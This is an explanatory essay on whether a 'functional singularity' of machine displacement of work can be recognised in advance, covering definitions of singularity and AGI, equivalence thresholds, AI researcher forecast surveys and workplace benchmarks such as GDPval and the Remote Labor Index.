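# Can a Functional Singularity Be Identified in Advance, or Only in Retrospect?

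## What is a functional singularity?

A functional singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines take over workplace functions from people at an exponentially growing rate, while people become less and less able to forecast events and agree on policy. Marc Saner and Wendell Wallach introduced the term in *Technological Unemployment, AI, and Workplace Standardization* (2015), a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Saner was then at the University of Ottawa's Institute for Science, Society and Policy, and Wallach at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics.

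The term appears near the end of the paper, where Saner and Wallach conceded that the idea "lacks analytical specificity" and that people might recognise a functional singularity only in retrospect. They also hoped to forestall it. These two statements are in tension, because people who wait until they can recognise the event will be too late to prevent it.

### The debate that the paper addressed

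The paper's main subject is technological unemployment, a term John Maynard Keynes coined in 1930 for the loss of jobs to machines. By 2015, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the economists Nouriel Roubini and Larry Summers had all commented on the prospect. Saner and Wallach complained that enthusiasts and critics alike were looking at only half of the issue. Both groups tried to work out how fast artificial intelligence and robotics would advance, where the limits lay and how society would be affected, but they paid little attention to the workplaces the machines would enter.

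They argued that this habit drew attention to extreme, speculative and distant endpoints such as superintelligence, and away from decisions that governments and employers could already make about schooling and the design of work. They pointed to climate research as a field that had moved past the same habit. Its scenarios at first dealt with physical processes and later assessed physical and socio-economic changes together.

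Saner and Wallach's example of a one-sided estimate was a 2013 Oxford study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 per cent of jobs in the United States at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne rated telemarketers and accountants as extremely vulnerable, and athletic trainers and clergy as fairly safe. Saner and Wallach thought the true share of jobs at high risk might be significantly higher or lower once analysts also considered how standardised each kind of work was becoming.

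### The convergence argument

The argument starts from functional equivalence, which means that what a machine can do matches what a workplace requires closely enough that the machine could take the human's place. Engineers can bring this about by building a more capable machine. Employers can also bring it about, usually without meaning to, by making the job more regular and predictable. If both happen at once, the gap between the machine's abilities and the job's requirements closes faster than anyone watching only the machines would expect.

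Saner and Wallach then gave reasons to think that the human side was moving. In education, they cited the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which ranks countries by their pupils' test results. Governments adjust their curricula to climb the ranking, so pupils in different countries learn more of the same things. This makes it easier for employers to hire people trained elsewhere. The worry is that teaching towards what examiners can measure leaves less room for creativity, care, communication and touch, which are harder for machines to supply.

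Saner and Wallach's workplace example was ISO 9000, a family of international standards for quality management. A firm that adopts such a system writes down what each process must deliver and measures whether it does so. This makes work more consistent and easier to outsource. It also gives engineers something close to a specification for a machine, which Saner and Wallach called "engineering for functional equivalence". They saw the same tendency in performance targets for public services, staff surveillance and codes of acceptable speech. They added, half in jest, that politicians who recite their party's lines would be easy to replace.

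A call centre shows how the two sides can reinforce each other. Software lets a company move its call centre to a country with lower wages. The new staff spend much of their time reading English sentences from a screen using the same software, so the work is more scripted than it was before the move. Scripts are easier to automate than conversations, so the technology that standardised the job also made it easier to introduce more technology.

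Coffee shops are a plainer example. Saner and Wallach wrote that employees in the most productive shops behave like "mobile animatronics that speak pre-recorded sentences" while increasingly competent machines make the drinks. The staff may use their judgement, but nobody encourages them to.

The paper gives no measurements to support these illustrations. It has no index of how standardised work has become, and it does not trace the automation of any job to its earlier standardisation. The argument holds without such evidence, because a match can come about from either side. But Saner and Wallach left open how much the human side contributes: "Our argument is not about numbers, but about methodological perspective."

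Machine capability is far easier to document, and it has improved a lot since 2015. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* reports research by MIT FutureTech which found that AI can already complete between 50 and 75 per cent of text-based work tasks without edits. The researchers found performance rising across many tasks, without sudden jumps. But such figures measure only machine performance and omit how the tasks themselves are changing, which was Saner and Wallach's original complaint.

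### Equivalence is not yet displacement

Displacement is the transfer of a task from human workers to machines, whether or not the workers lose their jobs. Saner and Wallach were clear that equivalence only makes displacement possible. Whether it happens depends on price, maintenance costs and adaptability, among other things. For example, a call centre will keep its staff, even if a system can answer calls as well as they do, when running the system costs more than their wages or every change to the company's products means weeks of reconfiguration.

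Transfers can also be reversed. In his July 2026 post *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes employers who boast of cutting staff thanks to AI and then quietly rehire people. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which some executives attributed new hiring to the costs and limitations of AI. This is press evidence about some large employers and doesn't measure how common the pattern is. But it fits the distinction, because a firm can act on the belief that it has found an equivalent and then learn that it hasn't.

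The effect of displacement on employment depends on the supply of new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before. Saner and Wallach reasoned that if new tasks appear as fast as machines reach equivalence in old ones, there are still enough jobs, and the difficulty lies in training and adaptation. They thought this had arguably been the situation for two centuries, through steam engines, automobiles and factory robots. They made no forecast of unemployment.

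### The definition and what it leaves out

The paper moves from equivalence to the functional singularity in a single paragraph. Saner and Wallach defined a functional singularity by two conditions that must hold at the same time.

The first condition is exponential growth in the displacement of current workplace functions by machines. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. The condition covers only work that people do today, not work they might do later, so the number of jobs could in principle hold steady throughout.

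The second condition is people's growing inability "to forecast and agree on policy directions". This could mean either that people can no longer forecast where policy is heading, or that they can no longer forecast events in general and also cannot agree on what to do. The wider reading fits better with Saner and Wallach's image of an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from within which no light reaches an outside observer.

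They had good reason to think the idea unspecific. They gave no unit for counting functions, no rate of growth that would qualify and no measure of how badly forecasting must fail. They also did not derive the exponential growth from the convergence argument. Feedback like that in the call centre might produce such growth, but the paper has no model to show that it would.

The hope of forestalling the event is better founded than this vagueness suggests, because a government can work on a cause without knowing when its effect will come. Saner and Wallach considered it "next to impossible" to forecast future job functions and numbers reliably, and they were sceptical of both techno-optimists and neo-Luddites. They proposed acting on the causes, above all the way schools and employers standardise people. They did predict that disruption from a functional singularity would come long before superintelligence.

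Later work that uses "functional singularity" in this sense is hard to find, and other writers on labour have coined their own terms. *The occupational singularity*, a draft paper by Albuquerque, Araujo and Albuquerque, uses that phrase for a disruption, caused by cognitive technologies, that increases inequality.

### Neighbouring ideas

The word "singularity" can lead readers to confuse a functional singularity with older, better-known ideas. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) follows earlier writers in giving any singularity hypothesis three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a discontinuity in human history to which the growth leads. The table uses these components to distinguish the functional singularity from related ideas, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is not a singularity.

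| Idea | Quantity | Growth | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological singularity | General intelligence of self-improving machines | Exponential or faster | Human affairs become unpredictable or pass out of human control |
| Economic singularity | Paid tasks that machines do better and more cheaply than people | None specified | The great majority of people have no jobs |
| Functional singularity | Current workplace functions that machines have taken over | Exponential | People can no longer forecast events or agree on policy |
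| AGI | Range of cognitive work in which AI matches or exceeds people | None specified | None required |

The idea of a technological singularity goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a superior successor, which could build another, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge emphasized unpredictability, describing a point past which human models of the world stop working. Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea, predicted human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence by about 2045. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, summarized the concept as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence. Saner and Wallach's version keeps acceleration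 and discontinuity but drops superintelligence.

A less obvious difference is the kind of growth. Thorstad points out that most advocates of an intelligence explosion have in mind growth that is faster than exponential, usually hyperbolic. In one such model, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The simplest formula for hyperbolic growth, C/(T − t), includes the time T at which the quantity becomes infinite. The formula for exponential growth, A·e^(rt), has no such date, because the quantity grows by the same proportion in every period and no point on the curve is special. Saner and Wallach specified exponential growth, so their first condition does not determine when a functional singularity begins. Anyone who wants a starting date has to choose a threshold or look for a date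 in the second condition.

Thorstad considers the intelligence explosion implausible, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. His argument concerns the growth of machine intelligence, and he sets aside weaker economic claims as deserving separate consideration, so a reader can accept his argument and still take a functional singularity seriously.

The writer Calum Chace (2025) says that he coined "economic singularity" a decade earlier for the moment when there are no longer any jobs for the vast majority of people. A functional singularity is a period of rapid change that might stop well short of that end state. Chace's definition also counts any new work people might turn to, so it rules out full employment, which a functional singularity allows. The economist William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" differently, for explosive growth, which becomes possible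 when capital can very easily replace other inputs to production, as *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) notes.

AGI is a level of capability, and definitions differ on how high that level is. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for a functional singularity. Machines well short of AGI could displace much heavily scripted work, and an AGI that cost more than the people it could replace might displace very little. Harsh Shivam writes in *AI singularity explained* that commentators usually treat AGI as a milestone that could precede the technological singularity. He adds that people can in principle check whether AI has reached the threshold of recursive self-improvement, in which a machine improves its own successor without human direction. Nobody has proposed a comparable check for a functional singularity.

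The distinction matters more now that heads of AI companies speak of the singularity in the present tense. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk says much the same, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity in the singularity's foothills. All of them mean machines that speed up their own development. Axios adds that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, since companies must first redesign their workflows and workers must decide when to trust the systems. If Axios is right, self-improvement would begin before upheaval at work, which is hard to reconcile with the sequence Saner and Wallach expected.

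### Forecast, detection and retrospective dating

People can identify an event of this kind at three different times, and each calls for different evidence.

A forecast is made before the event begins. It needs either a trend that will continue or a leading indicator, which is a measurement that reliably changes before the event. Kurzweil's dates are forecasts, as was Vinge's 1993 remark that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

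Detection takes place while the event is under way and requires current measurements good enough to distinguish the start of a lasting change from a temporary surge. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a claim of this sort about the technological singularity in *Import AI 477*. He told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". His examples included mathematical problems that AI systems had helped to solve, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and a nearly tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. These examples bear on the pace of science and software, but provide little evidence of how many workplace functions have passed from people to machines.

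Retrospective dating happens after people know the consequences, so it can draw on complete records and on knowledge of which early changes lasted. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, believes the technological singularity can only be dated this way. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he argues that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so the feeling of having reached a critical moment is no evidence of one. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a related point from Bostrom, that a traveller who crosses a black hole's event horizon notices nothing, although there is no way back.

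Neither argument settles the question for displacement at work. Seth's objection applies to impressions, but an economist can count the tasks that machines take over each year and use those counts to test whether growth is exponential, even if they cannot identify one year as the start. Workplaces also leave records of who does what and at what cost, which provide the kind of evidence that Bostrom's traveller lacks. Saner and Wallach wrote only that recognition "may" have to wait for hindsight, so a forecast, or at least detection, could still succeed.

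## What would count as machines being equivalent to human workers?

Anyone trying to forecast or detect a functional singularity must first decide when a machine is equivalent to the worker it might replace. In few jobs would this happen at a clear moment, though Saner and Wallach called equivalence "a perfect match" and referred to "equivalency events", as though each could be dated. People don't match their job descriptions perfectly either, and an employer considering a machine usually wants to know whether it is good enough, for how much of the work and at what price.

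A threshold for equivalence must therefore specify whether it counts tasks, occupations or the whole economy, and what share of these machines must be able to do. It also needs a human standard, such as the median worker, an expert or the best person alive. The remaining choices are whether machines must also be cheaper than people, how often they may fail, whether employers may redesign the workplace to suit them, and whether the list of functions they must perform stays fixed. Some of these choices move the date when machines would reach the threshold by a few years, others by decades.

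### One occupation, many dates

An accounting clerk records transactions, reconciles statements and compiles financial reports. Much of this work follows explicit rules that programmers can write into software. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that as computers took on such work, employment in the occupation fell by 32 per cent and wages rose by 39 per cent. The job survived but became more specialised.

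For accounting clerks, the date of equivalence differs by decades depending on whether an analyst counts tasks or whole occupations. Counted by task, the first equivalences came in the last century, when machines overtook people at adding up ledger columns, but machines have not yet matched clerks across the whole job. Equivalence across the whole economy would come later still, because machines would also have to match nurses and electricians.

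Employment figures can't replace a threshold. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, yet jobs and pay moved in opposite directions. The wages of inventory clerks fell by 13 per cent while their employment grew by 175 per cent. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence of what the machines could do.

The required share matters because tasks differ in difficulty. If machines have to do most of the clerk's tasks, routine bookkeeping may be enough. If they have to do every task, the date depends on whichever takes longest to automate, which might be persuading an angry supplier to correct an invoice. Forecasts for different tasks can be many years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose pooled forecast gave at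 least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website by 2028. The same researchers expected it to take 17 years to reach even odds that a machine could install the wiring in a new house.

Even when people are asked about the same share of work, they disagree about when AI will be able to do it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, used a threshold of 80 per cent of a person's current work. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do that much of their own work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of workers in the United States. The two groups have different jobs, and Anthropic's staff also expect AI to improve faster, so the figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

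*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the MIT FutureTech research mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence on the human standard. The researchers had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. They chose tasks that involve a substantial amount of text. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A score of 7 meant that the manager could use the answer without edits, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

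When the same answers from the same machines were judged against three standards, 60 per cent were at least sufficient, 49.7 per cent were at least average and 27 per cent were superior. In office and administrative support, which includes accounting clerks, 63.9 per cent of answers were at least sufficient. A standard based on the best bookkeeper alive would be harder to meet, but it would matter little to a firm that has never employed such a person.

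The required reliability can change the result even more. Mertens and colleagues estimated that by the second quarter of 2024 the leading models could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, if a success rate of 60 per cent was acceptable. At 80 per cent, the feasible length never exceeded about five minutes, even for the newest models in the study, from late 2025. Success fell only slowly as tasks grew longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length, so a modest rise in the required success rate greatly reduces the feasible length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates rather than task length.

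Mertens and colleagues also project that AI's success rate at matching the quality of an average worker will reach 85 to 96 per cent by 2030 and nearly 100 per cent by 2035. Requiring near-perfect success would therefore delay equivalence by about five years. Both projections assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, which the researchers treat as a fast scenario.

An average success rate also leaves out how much each failure costs. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $3 per invoice and never makes a mistake. A machine costs $0.50 per invoice, but each of its mistakes costs $50 to correct. The machine is cheaper only if its error rate stays below 5 per cent, since 0.50 + 0.05 × 50 = 3. In a country where wages are half as high but the machine's costs are the same, the clerk costs $1.50 per invoice and the limit falls to 2 per cent. A machine with an error rate of 3 per cent would be cheaper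 than the clerk in the first country and more expensive in the second. A machine can therefore match human workers on cost before or after it matches them on quality, and a firm may well replace people with a machine that does the work slightly worse.

Finally, whether a machine can do the clerk's job depends on the office. If suppliers send paper invoices with handwritten notes, the machine has to read and interpret them. If the firm makes every supplier fill in a standard electronic form, much older software can do the job. Changing the workplace in this way is the human side of Saner and Wallach's convergence, so a threshold must specify which workplace the machine has to fit.

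Mertens and colleagues tested models under conditions closer to a rebuilt workplace than an existing one. Each example included all the information the task required, so the models did not have to open files or ask colleagues questions. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that supplying this information can be difficult or expensive in a real firm. Their success rates are best read as estimates of how well models perform tasks when someone else has already gathered and sorted the information.

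### Every task or every occupation

In surveys of AI researchers, the predicted date of human-level performance can change greatly when only the question changes. The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of these surveys since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and asked about human-level performance in two ways.

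One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerned "full automation of labor", which exists when the same is true of every occupation. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it didn't matter whether any employer would use the machines.

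The pooled forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and the same chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

The years 2047 and 2116 are when an average of the participants' probability curves reaches 50 per cent. Each participant linked three dates to three probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to those answers before averaging the curves. People often call the resulting years medians, which is slightly misleading because half of the participants did not necessarily name an earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so the published years depend partly on the analysts' choices.

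No statistical adjustment of that kind explains a 69-year gap. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected AI to surpass people at everything, including AI research, and then to sit idle for generations.

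Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. The occupations they named were most often in computing and mathematics, which suggests that some of them were thinking of their own jobs.

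Another possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and pictured employers actually replacing their staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's wording rules this out. If specialists who study the survey can misread it that way, some respondents probably did too.

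Even the format of the answer had a large effect. Grace and colleagues gave half of the participants fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance of machines that could do every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally because they had no evidence that either was more accurate.

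The gap between tasks and occupations also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the survey's 50 per cent date for full automation of labour was 122 years away, compared with 45 years for high-level machine intelligence.

The latest round, covered in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, produced a similar gap. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results published in September 2026, the 50 per cent date is now 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Both dates are earlier than in 2023, but they are still 56 years apart, and AI Impacts still has no clear explanation for the gap. The researchers gave their answers in December 2024, and only 10 per cent of those invited responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented,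 because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

The two dates can't both be sound forecasts of what the questions literally describe. They differ by more than half a century, largely because of how the question was asked, and citing only one as the year machines will match people hides that difference.

### Two definitions of AGI

Organisations that define artificial general intelligence (AGI) have to make the same choices. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft later made this definition part of a contract, so its meaning had financial consequences.

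The charter leaves most of the choices open. It does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, and it does not mention cost or reliability. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. These measures can give different answers. If machines could do all the work of the lower-paid 60 per cent of workers, they would cover most hours but perhaps less than half of all wages.

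Weighting work by its economic value creates a further difficulty, because the price of a task usually falls when machines can do it very cheaply. Calculation by hand was once a paid occupation and now has almost no market value. The work that machines have mastered could therefore shrink as a share of economically valuable work, so machines could keep improving and still not do most of it.

A more exact definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs monthly surveys about the future of AI with a panel including computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is harder to meet than the charter's because it covers every occupation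 in its range and compares machines with highly skilled people. It is also easier in one way, because a system could qualify without being able to lay bricks or lift a patient.

An older survey used a more specific definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports researchers' 2019 forecasts about machines that could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. An analyst could in principle check each task, because the survey used the O\*NET list, but nobody can apply the charter's definition this way until someone settles what it means.

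| Definition | Work that machines must be able to do | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, task question | Every task | Human workers, on quality and cost |
| Grace and colleagues, occupation question | Every occupation | Human workers, on quality and cost |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | More than 90 per cent of the tasks in O\*NET | Median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified |
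| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Professional at the 90th percentile |

Under a loose enough definition, AGI may already be here. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3 per cent of the researchers thought such a system existed. The sample is too small to represent the field. The definition also has no fixed share of work, list of tasks or cost requirement, so researchers who agreed on every fact about today's systems could still give different answers.

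### A list that keeps changing

Saner and Wallach's definition covers "current workplace functions". To apply "current", an analyst could fix the list of functions on a particular day or keep updating it.

In 1800 most American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 per cent do. Machines now do most of the ploughing, threshing, spinning and carrying that filled working days then. Measured against a list of the tasks people did in 1800, displacement is nearly complete, but people still have work to do because most of today's work was never on that list.

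The economists David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured this renewal in *New Frontiers* (2024). They compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and recorded the new ones. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. Some new titles, such as wind turbine technician, came from new technology, while others, such as sommelier, came more from changing tastes and rising incomes.

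Job titles are an imperfect measure of new tasks. A new title may just rename old work, and the work under an old title can change completely, as it did for accounting clerks when software took over much of their job. Still, a large share of today's work clearly would not appear on any list from 1940.

Two correct descriptions of the same economy can differ widely depending on whether the list of functions is fixed or updated. Suppose an economy has 100 functions, all done by people. Each year machines take over five of the original functions, and five new ones appear for people. After 20 years, machines have taken over everything on the fixed list, but people still have 100 functions on the updated list.

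The fixed list also limits how long displacement can grow exponentially. If machines take over one of the 100 functions in the first year and twice as many each year after that, they will have taken over 63 after six years and will run out of functions during the seventh. Exponential growth could last longer on an updated list, but only if new functions appear fast enough and machines take those over too.

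The creation of new work for people in the past does not guarantee that it will continue. If machines could do each new task as soon as it appeared, updating the list would not add any tasks that only people could do. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) treats job loss, the gradual reshaping of jobs and the creation of new ones as effects that AI could have at the same time. A fixed list can record the losses but not the new jobs. Some new work may also remain with people because customers want a person to do it. The AI Impacts surveys exclude such work, so an economy could meet both of their definitions and still have many people in paid jobs.

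Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They keep a basket of goods fixed for a time, then replace it and link the new series to the old one. Economists could treat workplace functions the same way, using one list from 2015 and another from 2025, and record displacement separately for each. The 2015 list would be the natural choice for testing Saner and Wallach's idea as they wrote it, and later lists would show whether machines were also taking over work that had appeared since.

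### Vagueness and the poverty line

Even if everyone agreed on these choices, they would still need an exact cut-off. Suppose the accounting clerk's job consists of 200 tasks of similar importance. A machine that can do none of them is not equivalent to the clerk, and a machine that can do all 200 is. It seems absurd that any single task could make the difference, with 159 tasks falling short and 160 being enough. But if one more task never makes the difference, a machine could learn all 200 tasks one at a time without ever becoming equivalent.

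This is a version of an ancient Greek puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Philosophers call a word vague when it clearly applies to some things and clearly doesn't apply to others, with no obvious boundary between them. They disagree about what the puzzle shows. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that words such as "heap" do have exact boundaries, but that we cannot know where they are. On Kit Fine's account in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), a statement is true if it is true under every reasonable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false under every one, and neither otherwise.

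Fine's approach suits this subject because it lets an analyst identify a period without choosing an exact day. If equivalence means giving acceptable answers at least half of the time, the models tested by Mertens and colleagues passed if "acceptable" meant sufficient, missed by 0.3 percentage points if it meant average, and failed clearly if it meant superior. In Fine's terms, it was neither true nor false that they had reached equivalence. If the projections are right, success rates for superior answers will reach 78 to 91 per cent by 2030, and the models will then pass under all three readings.

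Hindsight helps much less with vagueness than with ignorance. Historians may eventually learn from better records how many of the clerk's tasks machines could do in a given year, but not whether 159 was enough. Williamson's hidden boundary would still be impossible to find. Hindsight can, however, give a reason to prefer one cut-off to another. If firms began to replace clerks in large numbers when machines could do about 160 of the tasks, historians would have good grounds for drawing the line there. But they would be choosing it because of its consequences, which people who had to act earlier could not have known.

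An arbitrary line can still be useful, as the poverty line shows. In the 1960s Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, set the US line at three times the cost of a minimal diet, because families spent about a third of their income on food. A family one dollar above the line lives much like a family one dollar below it, but governments use the line anyway to compare groups and see whether poverty is rising or falling.

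Part of the comparison with poverty holds for machines. Economists can choose a cut-off before they see the data and keep it. They can also check whether their conclusions hold at a different cut-off, as careful researchers do with poverty. Mertens and colleagues similarly repeated their analysis at three levels of quality. The percentages differed greatly, but newer models outperformed older ones at every level, so the finding that performance is improving does not depend on which level is used.

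The comparison with income is weaker because income is a single quantity in dollars, whereas equivalence combines quality, cost, reliability and the range of tasks. One machine may be cheap but error-prone, while another is expensive but accurate. Deciding which is closer to the clerk requires weighting these factors, and reasonable people will weight them differently.

The more serious limit is that a poverty line only measures how many people are poor, while the idea of a functional singularity implies that society changes in character once a measure reaches a certain level. A cut-off at 80 per cent of the functions on a 2015 list would give a clear date once machines reached it. But reaching it would be no evidence that people had become less able to forecast events or agree on policy, so anyone trying to show that a functional singularity had begun would have to measure those changes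 separately.

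## Can equivalence be established by testing before machines are put to work?

Governments and employers would have notice before displacement began if laboratory tests could show whether a machine meets an employer's chosen threshold for equivalence. If only performance on the job can show this, they will find out when the change is already under way.

In a 2025 essay on their blog, AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it "a category error" to test a system on its own in a laboratory to see whether it outperforms people at their jobs. They argued that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world rather than a property of any system. In their view, whether a machine outperforms people at their jobs depends on how firms organise work around it, which other inventions support it and what society allows it to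 do.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher. Whether AI could outperform one depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not, so AI cannot perform the researcher's function, however capable it becomes. They expect similar obstacles in virtually every job. They also argue that testers cannot realistically simulate the disorder of a real workplace, so nobody will know whether a system could even in theory automate the work until AI has spread everywhere. They conclude that people can meaningfully judge a system to be AGI only in retrospect.

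Narayanan returned to the subject in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He compared AI agents to electricity in factories. A steam engine used to drive all of a factory's machines through gears and belts, and owners at first tried replacing it with an electric generator, which did not work. The benefits came some 40 years later, once owners had reorganised the whole factory around the assembly line. The example suggests that tests can also understate what a technology can do, as a trial of electric power in a factory built for steam would have done.

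Narayanan and Kapoor are right that equivalence is a relation between a machine and a workplace, and Saner and Wallach defined it that way too. But people can test that relation in advance if they have both the machine and the workplace. A firm with a hundred offices, for example, can try a machine in one of them. The example of the medical researcher shows that a rule can prevent displacement, not that the machine could not do the work, and a government can change a rule much faster than engineers can build a new capability. The argument against testing in advance is strongest for definitions that cover most of the economy, which nobody can assemble for a trial, and much weaker for one task in one firm.

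*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduces OpenAI's test of the same name, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It notes that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, so figures on adoption and growth arrive late. It therefore proposes measuring directly what the machines can do, to get evidence before employers adopt them. The value of that evidence depends on how closely the test resembles the job.

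### Tests built from real work

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours each on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a machine and a person. The blinding was imperfect because some models' work had recognisable patterns and Grok's occasionally included its name.

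When the test launched in 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The experts judged 47.6 per cent of its work to be as good as the human version or better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 per cent for that later model. OpenAI, which makes both the model and the test, measured this figure itself.

That does not mean GPT-5.5 could take over 85 per cent of the work in these occupations. GDPval's instructions, like those in the study by Mertens and colleagues, contain everything needed for the task. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge.

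Someone must also check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 finished tasks in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than an expert, who took 404. An expert then needed 109 minutes to review the result. In their calculation, the expert accepts it 39 per cent of the time and otherwise does the whole task again, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The firm therefore gets the work done only 1.12 times as fast. Better models would raise that figure, but as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, the work will be done less than four times as fast.

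*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid for, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and audio production. Most came from professionals on the platform Upwork. Each project included the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product. On average, the projects had taken people 28.9 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version as the commissioned work and whether it met the brief as well as the freelancer's.

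The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Many failures were basic. More than a third of the machines' submissions were incomplete, and over a sixth had corrupt or unusable files. In one kind of failure, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

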